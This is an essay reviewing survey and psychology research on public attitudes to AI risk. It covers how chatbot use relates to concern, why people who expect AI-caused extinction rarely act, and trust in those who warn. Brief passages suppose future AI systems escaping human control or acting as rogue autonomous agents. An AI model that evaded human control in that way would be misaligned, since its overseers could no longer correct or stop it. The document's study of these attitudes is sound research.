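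Whatever its cause, this optimism about faring better than others hardly applies to extinction. A careful worker can hope to keep a job that colleagues lose to AI, but nobody can reasonably expect to survive the extinction of humanity. People may still be optimistic that extinction won't happen.

### The product and the hazard

"AI" can mean a chatbot that people already use or a future system that might escape human control. Chatbot users are familiar with the technology and can stop using it. Nobody is familiar with the future system because it does not exist yet, and refusing to use it would not protect anyone.

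Surveys often leave people to decide which of these they are judging. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The largest group, 99 studies, concerned AI in general. The reviewers were surprised that almost none of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A respondent who calls AI "somewhat risky" may be averaging their views of a useful writing tool and of a small chance of disaster.

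Even the use of AI products is only partly voluntary. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and many of them presumably never asked for these summaries. Among employed adults, 38 per cent use chatbots at work, and their employers may have made that choice.

### Whether using AI lowers concern

Concern about AI has not fallen as use has spread, as it should have if familiarity with the product reassured people in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, when chatbots were new, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. The share who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, from 18 to 44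 per cent, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although a change in the question makes the comparison rough. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then returned to 39 per cent in 2026. In Slovenia, the University of Ljubljana (2026) found that use of generative AI had risen from 51 to 80 per cent of internet users in a year, and that concern had risen too.

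Using AI may make people less worried even though these trends don't show it, because the news they read could make them more worried at the same time. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports a Gallup finding that 71 per cent of people who use generative AI daily consider AI just another advance that humans will learn to use, compared with 35 per cent of those who never use it.

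*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, provides a more detailed comparison. The table gives the percentage in each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it at most "a few times", and heavy users had used it more than that.

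| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |

Heavy users think much better of AI overall than non-users do, yet they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Among heavy users, 29 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9 per cent of non-users, so they seem to see more benefits but many of the same harms. In the spring wave of the survey, heavy users weren't clearly less worried about their own jobs either. Among respondents who work, about 46 per cent of non-users, 39 per cent of light users and 42 per cent of heavy users were worried. However, The Decoder, reporting on a survey by Anthropic, describes people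 who use AI daily at work as much less worried about losing their jobs, so the evidence on this everyday harm is mixed.

Age can confuse comparisons between people who use AI and people who don't. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) correctly reported that young Americans use AI more than other age groups and are the most likely to expect it to harm society, but these findings do not establish the headline's claim. In an invented example, 80 of 100 young people use AI, and 36 of the users and 12 of the non-users expect harm. Among 100 older people, 30 use AI, and 8 of the users and 29 of the non-users expect harm. In total, 48 young people and 37 older people expect harm, which matches the percentages Pew found for adults under 30 and those aged 50 and over. Yet in both age groups, users are less likely than non-users to expect harm.

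### Selection and two experiments

The gap between users and non-users could arise even if using AI changed nobody's mind. If 25 of 100 worried people and 75 of 100 unworried people use it, a quarter of users will be worried, compared with three-quarters of non-users. Occupation can also produce a gap. The University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* reports on a German survey about generative AI and jobs, in which 13 per cent of users saw a threat, compared with 37 per cent of non-users. But only 14 per cent of professionals and managers saw one, compared with 30 per cent of manual workers, and professionals and managers were also the most likely to see the technology as an opportunity.

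People who worry about AI don't always avoid it. In British data from *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), 21 per cent of people who named climate impact as a risk of AI used generative AI frequently, compared with only 11 per cent of those who named loss of human agency. Perhaps people worried about the climate are younger.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided this problem in *Rage Against the Machine?*, an experiment that assigned use at random. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age people in the UK three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group became more positive about AI, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. This group was also less likely to see AI as a threat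 to humanity or to support government limits on its use, and did not become more afraid for their own jobs.

This is the best evidence that use itself reassures people. However, everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so it cannot show how a determined non-user would react. Participants also answered the questions straight after the tasks, and the phrase "a threat to humanity" is vague enough to cover mass unemployment as well as extinction.

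In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) found a narrower effect. In April 2023 they randomly assigned some of 220 people to a short conversation with a chatbot. Those who had the conversation became less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in concrete settings such as medicine, but no less afraid of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. One would expect this if familiarity with the product does not carry over to the hazard. But the study was small. With two equal groups, 220 people are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, whereas 1,041 are enough to detect one below 0.2. Schmidt and colleagues could therefore easily have missed an effect of the size that Haslberger and colleagues might have found.

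### Use and fear of catastrophe

None of the 13 areas in the Annenberg survey is a catastrophe, and surveys that ask about extinction tend to break down the results by respondents' knowledge of AI or occupation, not by their use of AI. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI may end the human race, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In another YouGov survey, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end humanity, about the same as the 41 per cent of all adults.

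Knowing about AI is different from using it, and people who fear extinction may read more about AI because of that fear. Still, these figures don't support the idea that the fear comes from ignorance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for one hypothetical hazard. Members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to think that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it.

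Using a chatbot probably makes people feel better about AI in general, at least for a while. It is still unclear whether it also makes them think a catastrophe is less likely. If it does, that would be a reason for caution, because using an assistant that reliably improves emails gives people almost no information about whether anyone could control a far more capable system.

### Control by whom, and over what

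Personal control is the ability to limit one's own exposure, for example by keeping medical records away from a chatbot. It can prevent some everyday harms but not those from a system that endangers everyone, so people have to rely on institutions for protection. However, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten doubt that companies will develop and use it responsibly.

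Firm regulation does not guarantee control over an AI system, which might not do what its makers intended even if the company follows every rule. Everyday use does little to prepare people for this idea, since chatbots mostly wait for instructions. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while about a third disagreed. Yet Futurism reported a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67 per cent expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. A person can hold both beliefs, because a tool that follows instructions can still disrupt the labour market. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will be a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts who knew one concept from safety research were much less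 likely to think that people can always turn an AI off (15 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it).

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans which of two of these failures of control concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll came soon after prominent warnings about rogue agents, so the result suggests that newer and stranger dangers do not always frighten people more. People have long experience of how much damage human malice can do, and that kind of familiarity may make a danger easier to believe in.

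The question measures only which danger worries people more, so the 52 per cent may also worry about autonomous agents. It also does not separate ordinary harms from catastrophe. People who worry about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen belong among the 52 per cent, and they are worried about catastrophic AI risk. They already have reason to want stronger control by institutions, but anyone warning them about autonomous agents would also have to explain how a system could escape the control of well-meaning people.

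## Why people can expect a catastrophe and not act on it

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53 per cent of American adults thought AI would probably destroy humanity. Four months later, about 300 people marched in London in what campaigners called the largest protest ever to focus on AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that if so many people really believed this, we would expect enormous petitions, boycotts or a bloc of single-issue voters. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people might expect a disaster and do nothing about it. But part of the gap between belief and action comes from the two figures, which measure less than they appear to.

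### The survey and the march

In the survey, 1,770 adults rated how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, 20 per cent answered "very likely" and 34 per cent "somewhat likely", a total of 53 per cent after rounding. Because the question set no time limit, this total would include someone who expects it to happen in 500 years. The results show no "not sure" answers for this question, although 13 per cent gave that answer to the previous one.

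Other answers in the same survey are hard to reconcile with the 53 per cent who thought AI would probably destroy humanity. Only 47 per cent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6 per cent of the sample expected destruction but did not call the effect mostly negative. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 per cent called both likely. Many people probably judged each prediction by whether it sounded plausible, without comparing it with their other answers.

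The protest figure is reasonably solid. PauseAI (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, reported "more than 300" marchers on 28 February, and PauseAI UK later gave a figure of around 300. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, attendance peaked at about 300, and a co-organiser counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly after the march. Some marchers were illustrators angry about AI companies copying their work, and others were worried about data centres' water use, so the number who came because they feared extinction was smaller still.

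A larger march soon broke the record. About 1,000 people marched in London on 21 November 2026, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The survey was also American and the earlier march British, and most people with an opinion on a subject never march about it. Even so, the few hundred people at the earlier march were a very small turnout for a city of about nine million.

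### What people mean by "likely"

People's belief that a catastrophe is coming looks weaker when researchers ask for a number instead of a word. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, and the median was about 15 per cent.

These two results are compatible because the answers are spread very unevenly. Suppose eleven people answer 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 15, 20, 30, 50, 50 and 90 per cent. The most common answer is 1, the median is 15 and the mean is 24. A journalist could truthfully report any of these as what the group believes. Some of the high answers may not be estimates. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* that people often say "50 per cent" when they mean they have no idea.

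The median was 15 per cent, so at least half of the respondents put the chance at or below that, and few people would call a 15 per cent chance "likely". The Yahoo/YouGov question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference between the surveys. The rest may come from people using "somewhat likely" for anything they take seriously.

Fewer people name AI as an extinction risk when they have to think of it themselves than when they see it on a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9 per cent of the British public would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons, and 25 per cent for asteroids and other cosmic events. When an earlier YouGov poll included AI on a list, about 17 per cent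 chose it. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until prompted, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

American results are similar. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 16 per cent chose AI and 55 per cent chose nuclear war. This suggests that most people don't see AI as the main threat. It is consistent with the 53 per cent, since a person can think AI will probably destroy humanity and still rank three other dangers above it.

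Based on these figures, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of people believe in the risk of extinction from AI strongly enough that one might expect them to act on it. That leaves fewer people whose inaction needs explaining, but a tenth of American adults is still more than 25 million people.

### Feelings and memories

One psychological explanation is the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by feeling. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested it in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*. In their first experiment, participants who rated the risks and benefits of hazards under time pressure had a stronger tendency to see beneficial things as less risky than participants without time pressure, as one would expect if people rely more on their feelings when they have less time to think.

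In the second experiment, participants read a short text about a technology such as nuclear power. The text described only its risks or only its benefits, as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text contained no information about risk. Efendić and colleagues later repeated this experiment with a larger sample and found broadly the same pattern.

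In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them helpful. The affect heuristic would lead such people to underrate AI's dangers, which may explain why some of them dismiss the idea of catastrophe. The heuristic cannot explain why someone who predicts the destruction of humanity does nothing about it, because that person already rates the risk as high.

*Risk as feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that people's fear of a danger can differ from their estimate of the risk, and that behaviour often follows the fear. For example, a person who is afraid of flying may know that crashes are rare. AI extinction could be the reverse case, where someone accepts the argument but isn't afraid, and so doesn't act. To test this, researchers would have to measure fear, risk estimates and behaviour in the same people, which opinion polls do not do.

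Memory may also matter, because people using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, giving them one true figure as a reference point, such as 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, relative to quiet ones, such as diabetes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

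These errors may also have a cause other than availability. People who are unsure about a set of numbers tend to guess towards the middle, so they overestimate the low numbers and underestimate the high ones. But this tendency cannot explain why people judge homicide and stroke to have about equal death tolls, when the actual tolls are very different.

Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so availability (how easily examples come to mind) could explain why so few people name AI as a risk without a prompt. But almost everyone has seen a film in which machines attack humanity, which could make such a catastrophe easy to imagine. Availability could therefore explain either a low or a high estimate of the risk, so it does not explain much until someone measures what comes to mind when people think about AI.

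### Small probabilities and large numbers

Strong emotions can make people less sensitive to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, kisses, and electric shocks*, asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
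|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the price people would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, but the price they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that the possibility of a shock arouses most of the fear, so further increases in its probability add little. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing money and things*, offered the more mundane explanation that people can easily work out 1 per cent of $20 but have no obvious way to put a price on 1 per cent of a shock.

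If people respond to extinction risk as they did to the risk of the shock, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 per cent may feel about as worried as someone who puts it at 30 per cent. This would explain why higher estimates don't lead many more people to protest. But people should then already be quite worried at 1 per cent, which makes the general lack of action harder to explain.

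*Insensitivity to the value of human life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that participants typically valued each life less when more people were in danger. They decided how many lives a medical grant would have to save to be worth funding. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. It would have stayed at 9,000 if participants had valued every life equally, and risen to 174,000 if they had cared only about the proportion saved.

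A well-known finding that statistics can weaken sympathy may not be real, so it is a poor basis for explaining public inaction on AI. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), participants could donate part of a $5 payment to a charity. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after reading both. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the comparison with about a thousand people and found no such effect.

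Even if sympathy does fade as numbers grow, extinction differs from the cases in these studies, which ask people about distant strangers. The eight billion victims of extinction would include everyone's own family, so a parent who believes it is coming already has a particular child to worry about.

### How bad people think extinction would be

People may not see extinction as much worse than other disasters. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

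With today's population, the first difference, between no catastrophe and one that kills 80 per cent of people, is about 6.4 billion deaths. The second, between that catastrophe and extinction, is about 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only those deaths will choose the first as the greater difference. Anyone who also counts the people who might have lived in later centuries has reason to choose the second, because humanity can recover from the loss of 80 per cent but not from extinction. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad".

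In a study by Schubert and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of participants judged human extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they saw a greater difference between extinction and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people than between that catastrophe and none at all. The share rose to a little under half when the victims were zebras or when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. It was about half when the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and roughly three-quarters when survival would lead to a very good future. The researchers concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and give little thought to the future.

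Most participants thought that humanity should try to prevent extinction, and a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people would also be reason enough to act, so this finding does not explain why people fail to do so. It does suggest that the word "extinction" adds less to a warning than philosophers might expect. A permanent loss of human control that killed nobody might move people even less, since there would be no immediate deaths to focus on, although Schubert and colleagues did not test that case.

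### Believing that the end is near

A 2026 study by Matthew Billet and colleagues suggests that people who think the world is ending don't necessarily give up. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the study measured five aspects of people's beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will cause it, how much personal control people have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The main survey covered 1,409 American adults, including members of several religious groups and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime, though this share may not hold for the whole country because the researchers recruited for religious variety.

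Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme measures, such as spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Only the belief that a divine force would cause the end was associated with less support for extreme measures. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated the risks more but also supported extreme measures more. The researchers could not explain this result.

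The study is observational, so it cannot show that these beliefs cause the responses. Only about 280 people would have read about technological risks, and they answered for a category in which AI was one example. Still, the results count against the idea that expecting doom makes people passive. They also show how easily people can support drastic action such as martial law in a questionnaire, which takes far less effort than joining a march.

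### Competition among worries

People worry more about other things. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 14 per cent of Americans were "very concerned" that a technology will end the human race, and 41 per cent were at least "somewhat concerned". By comparison, 84 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79 per cent about its effect on children's development. In an older YouGov poll, 46 per cent were concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

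Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that one fear displaces another. The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of this idea because it gave many people a large new worry at once. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) found that people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about climate change. But public attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose.

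Attention therefore seems to be more limited than worry. A person who has rent to pay may be as frightened of AI as anyone else when a pollster asks, but then not think about it again for a month. Limited attention fits the difference between prompted and unprompted answers better than the other mechanisms do.

### When doing nothing is reasonable

All of these explanations assume that inaction is a mistake. It may not be. Suppose that taking part in a protest costs a person c, that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by d, and that the person values avoiding the catastrophe at V. Joining the protest is worthwhile if

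d × V > c.

The probability of the catastrophe matters to this calculation only as an upper limit on d, the reduction in risk, since nobody can lower a 15 per cent risk by more than 15 points. Someone who becomes convinced that the risk is 50 per cent instead of 15 has no more reason to march unless marching has also become more likely to work.

Suppose a person values a free afternoon at £50 and their own survival at £2 million. If they care only about their own survival, they should join a march against AI risk only if doing so lowers the risk by more than 1 in 40,000. No ordinary marcher can expect to have that much influence. But someone who values all eight billion lives equally should march for a reduction of about 1 in 320 trillion, if marching is the best use of the afternoon. Most people care about others, but not about everyone equally, so the calculation doesn't settle what they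 should do. It does show that someone can sincerely believe AI will probably kill everyone and still stay at home.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when everyone benefits from a success whether or not they helped to achieve it, each person has an incentive to leave the work to others. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), a field experiment with university students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march. They gave some students accurate information about how many fellow students planned to go. Students who learned they had underestimated this number became less likely to attend, and those who learned they had overestimated it became more likely to.

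Recent events also fit the idea that people weigh how much effort an action takes. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that after prominent warnings in September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Signing up takes a minute. In the same week, about two dozen protesters gathered outside a technology conference in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). But signing up may also require less fear than marching does. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change people's efficacy (their belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out) without changing how frightened they are.

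Protests against nuclear weapons favour the cost-benefit explanation. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race, while PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two participants. Nuclear war also threatened unimaginable numbers of people with an uncertain and unprecedented disaster, so whatever numbs people to AI extinction should have numbed the nuclear protesters too. But they had a simple demand, a freeze on new weapons, and large organisations that had spent years building support for it.

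Individual powerlessness probably explains more of the remaining gap than numbness does, and scarce attention probably explains much of the rest. But a legislator or a senior engineer at an AI company could change the risk far more than one marcher in London could, so people in such positions who expect a catastrophe have a much weaker excuse for doing nothing.

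## Trust in those who warn and those who reassure

Most people who hear that AI could end humanity have neither the time nor the training to assess the laboratory studies and theoretical arguments behind the claim, so they largely judge the speaker instead. Warnings and reassurances raise different doubts when they come from the head of an AI company than when they come from an academic. Risk researchers have long known that people who trust the managers of a hazard tend to think it less risky, but they still disagree about why.

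### Values, past performance and ability

Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, use a common definition of trust, a willingness to "accept vulnerability" because one expects good intentions or behaviour from someone else. This definition covers several beliefs, and a person can hold one without the others. The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist separate trust from confidence. Trust, in their narrower sense, rests on the belief that someone shares one's values and will therefore choose well in a situation that nobody foresaw. Confidence rests on past performance. Passengers board an airliner because airliners nearly always land safely, and can do so without any opinion about the airline's values. Belief in competence differs from both, because people can think a burglar is skilled at opening locks without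 thinking he shares their values, and can think a newly qualified surgeon is able before she has any record.

Few people doubt that AI companies are good at building AI. But no company has controlled a system far more capable than any person, so there is no record to support confidence that one could. Trust therefore has to rest on judgments about values, particularly whether the people in charge would put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict.

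Surveys have trouble separating people's confidence in authorities from their beliefs about how motivated those authorities are to prevent harm. Pauer and colleagues asked about the two separately for the authorities that regulate each hazard. Earlier research had found the two answers to be strongly correlated. When a pollster asks only about "trust", respondents may have either in mind.

### Good news and bad news

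In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) described an experiment in which 103 college students rated how strongly each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, affected trust much more than good news, such as a year without any problems. The only good news that made a substantial difference was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal authority to shut the plant down.

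Slovic's asymmetry principle is that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He suggested that people notice accidents more than safe operation, give them more weight, and find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Distrust also tends to last because people who distrust a plant avoid contact that might change their minds. He saw the resulting conflicts as a side effect of participatory democracy and did not blame them on public ignorance.

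It is reasonable, up to a point, for an accident to lower trust more than a year without one raises it. Suppose a well-run plant has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without an accident, and a badly run plant has a 95 per cent chance. A year without an accident multiplies the odds that the plant is well run by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. An accident multiplies them by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so the plant would need about 39 accident-free years to make up for one accident. Someone who reassures the public by pointing out that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe is offering the same weak kind of evidence as one accident-free year.

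Slovic's students predicted their own reactions to imaginary news, which people may not do accurately. Later studies also found limits to the asymmetry. White and Eiser (2005) found that it depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous the hazard seemed. In two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. In Britain, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found that bad news about genetically modified (GM) food also affected trust more than good news did, but that people tended to interpret news in line with what they already believed.

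Prior trust can therefore protect an organisation from bad news, while an organisation that people already distrust can find that good news doesn't help. Distrust is the more pressing problem for AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years and was still higher than in 2023 and 2024, so it had not collapsed in the way a simple reading of the asymmetry principle might suggest.

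### When people know little about a hazard

People seem to rely on trust most when they know least. The standard evidence comes from Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), who asked 90 students about 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities correlated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit only for hazards the students felt they knew little about. AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, since hardly anyone feels knowledgeable about it.

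Pauer and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, including the original 25, and found a slight difference in the opposite direction. The standardised effect of trust on perceived risk was −0.15 among people with low knowledge and −0.18 among people with high knowledge. These effects are so close that trust probably matters about equally however much people think they know. The original result may have been due to chance in a small sample, or the internet may have changed how people use trust. The replication also relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, so someone who has watched a few videos about AI might count as highly knowledgeable.

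In an analysis they had not planned in detail, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered slightly more to people who felt they had too little personal control over a hazard (−0.13, compared with −0.10 for those who felt they had more). The pattern appeared only for hazards that people often encounter. Nobody has encountered an AI catastrophe, so the pattern may not apply to one, even though individuals cannot control it at all. AI was also not among the 33 hazards studied.

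### Cause or consequence

These results are all correlations between trust and perceived risk, which have at least two plausible explanations. People who trust a regulator may conclude that the technology is safe. Alternatively, people who like a technology may see it as safe and its regulators as trustworthy, because both judgments reflect the same general attitude. Advice to calm public fears by building trust makes sense only if trust lowers perceived risk.

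The two explanations predict different patterns. Let T be trust, R perceived risk and A acceptance of the technology, and leave aside whether the correlations are positive or negative. If trust affects acceptance only by changing perceived risk, then

r(T, A) = r(T, R) × r(R, A).

If acceptance shapes both of the other judgments, then

r(T, R) = r(T, A) × r(R, A).

Suppose acceptance has a correlation of 0.6 with trust and 0.7 with perceived risk. If acceptance affects both trust and perceived risk, those two should have a correlation of 0.42. If a survey does find 0.42, the opposite explanation, that trust affects perceived risk, which then affects acceptance, fits poorly. It would predict a correlation of only 0.29 between trust and acceptance instead of the observed 0.6.

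Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared the two explanations using three sets of British data on GM food. They concluded that trust in regulation reflected how acceptable people found GM food, rather than causing them to find it acceptable. Feelings about GM food accounted for much of the relationship between trust, risk, benefit and acceptance, as the affect heuristic predicts.

This counts against the simplest version of the view that trust comes first, but it does not establish the reverse. The second equation also holds if trust affects acceptance directly and acceptance then affects perceived risk. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) reviewed the dispute and concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most of the research consists of surveys, which provide limited information about causes. Experiments that change only trust would be more informative.

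The same uncertainty affects research on AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults about trust, perceived risk and support for regulation. The table shows how strongly each attitude was associated with support for slowing AI development. The third and fourth columns also adjust for age, gender, politics and other background characteristics.

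| Attitude | Simple correlation | Adjusted for the other kinds of trust | Also adjusted for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | – | 0.49 |

Bullock and colleagues report that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this relationship appears only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and AI systems. On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI. This is because people who trust the government also tend to trust the companies, which lowers their support for regulation.

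The effect of trust in companies roughly halves after adjustment for perceived risk. Perhaps trust makes AI seem less dangerous, which makes regulation seem less necessary. But people who simply like AI would also answer this way. The measure of perceived risk averages a question about extinction with three about other harms, so the survey cannot show how trust relates to catastrophic AI risk in particular.

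### Believing the warning and distrusting the speaker

Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is having unintended consequences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* compares how people see these groups' credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. People can doubt AI scientists' prudence and still think them brilliant. Views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became much more common in everyday life. They were also less divided by party than views of climate science, so people in both parties may still listen to a warning about AI.

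Most Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in them, 29 per cent had "not so much" and only 3 per cent had a lot. Yet in a poll taken earlier that month and reported by The Express Tribune, about half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned that the technology could kill humanity, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

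If both polls describe the same public, at least 24 per cent of Americans distrust AI leaders but think they mean their warnings. These views are consistent, because people have good reason to distrust someone who sincerely believes a product could kill everyone and keeps building it. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took the poll that asked about sincerity to mean that the public is largely "buying" what AI leaders say. The answers about sincerity cannot show that on their own, because people can think a warning is sincere but wrong. Better evidence is the same poll's finding that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

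People who distrust AI companies may not trust politicians either. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News survey in which voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. Independent bodies are the remaining option, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

### The developer who warns

People find speakers more credible when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when arguing that prosecutors should have more power than when arguing that they should have less. People may also find a company more credible when it warns about its own product, provided that the warning harms its interests.

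A company's warning that its product is dangerous is stronger evidence of sincerity when warnings hurt its business. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that believes its product is dangerous has a 60 per cent chance of saying so. If warnings drive customers away, a company that does not believe this might have only a 5 per cent chance of issuing one, so a warning multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 12. If warnings attract customers and investors, an insincere company might have a 40 per cent chance of issuing one, and a warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A listener who began at 50 per cent would end up 92 per cent sure of the company's sincerity in the first case and 60 per cent sure in the second.

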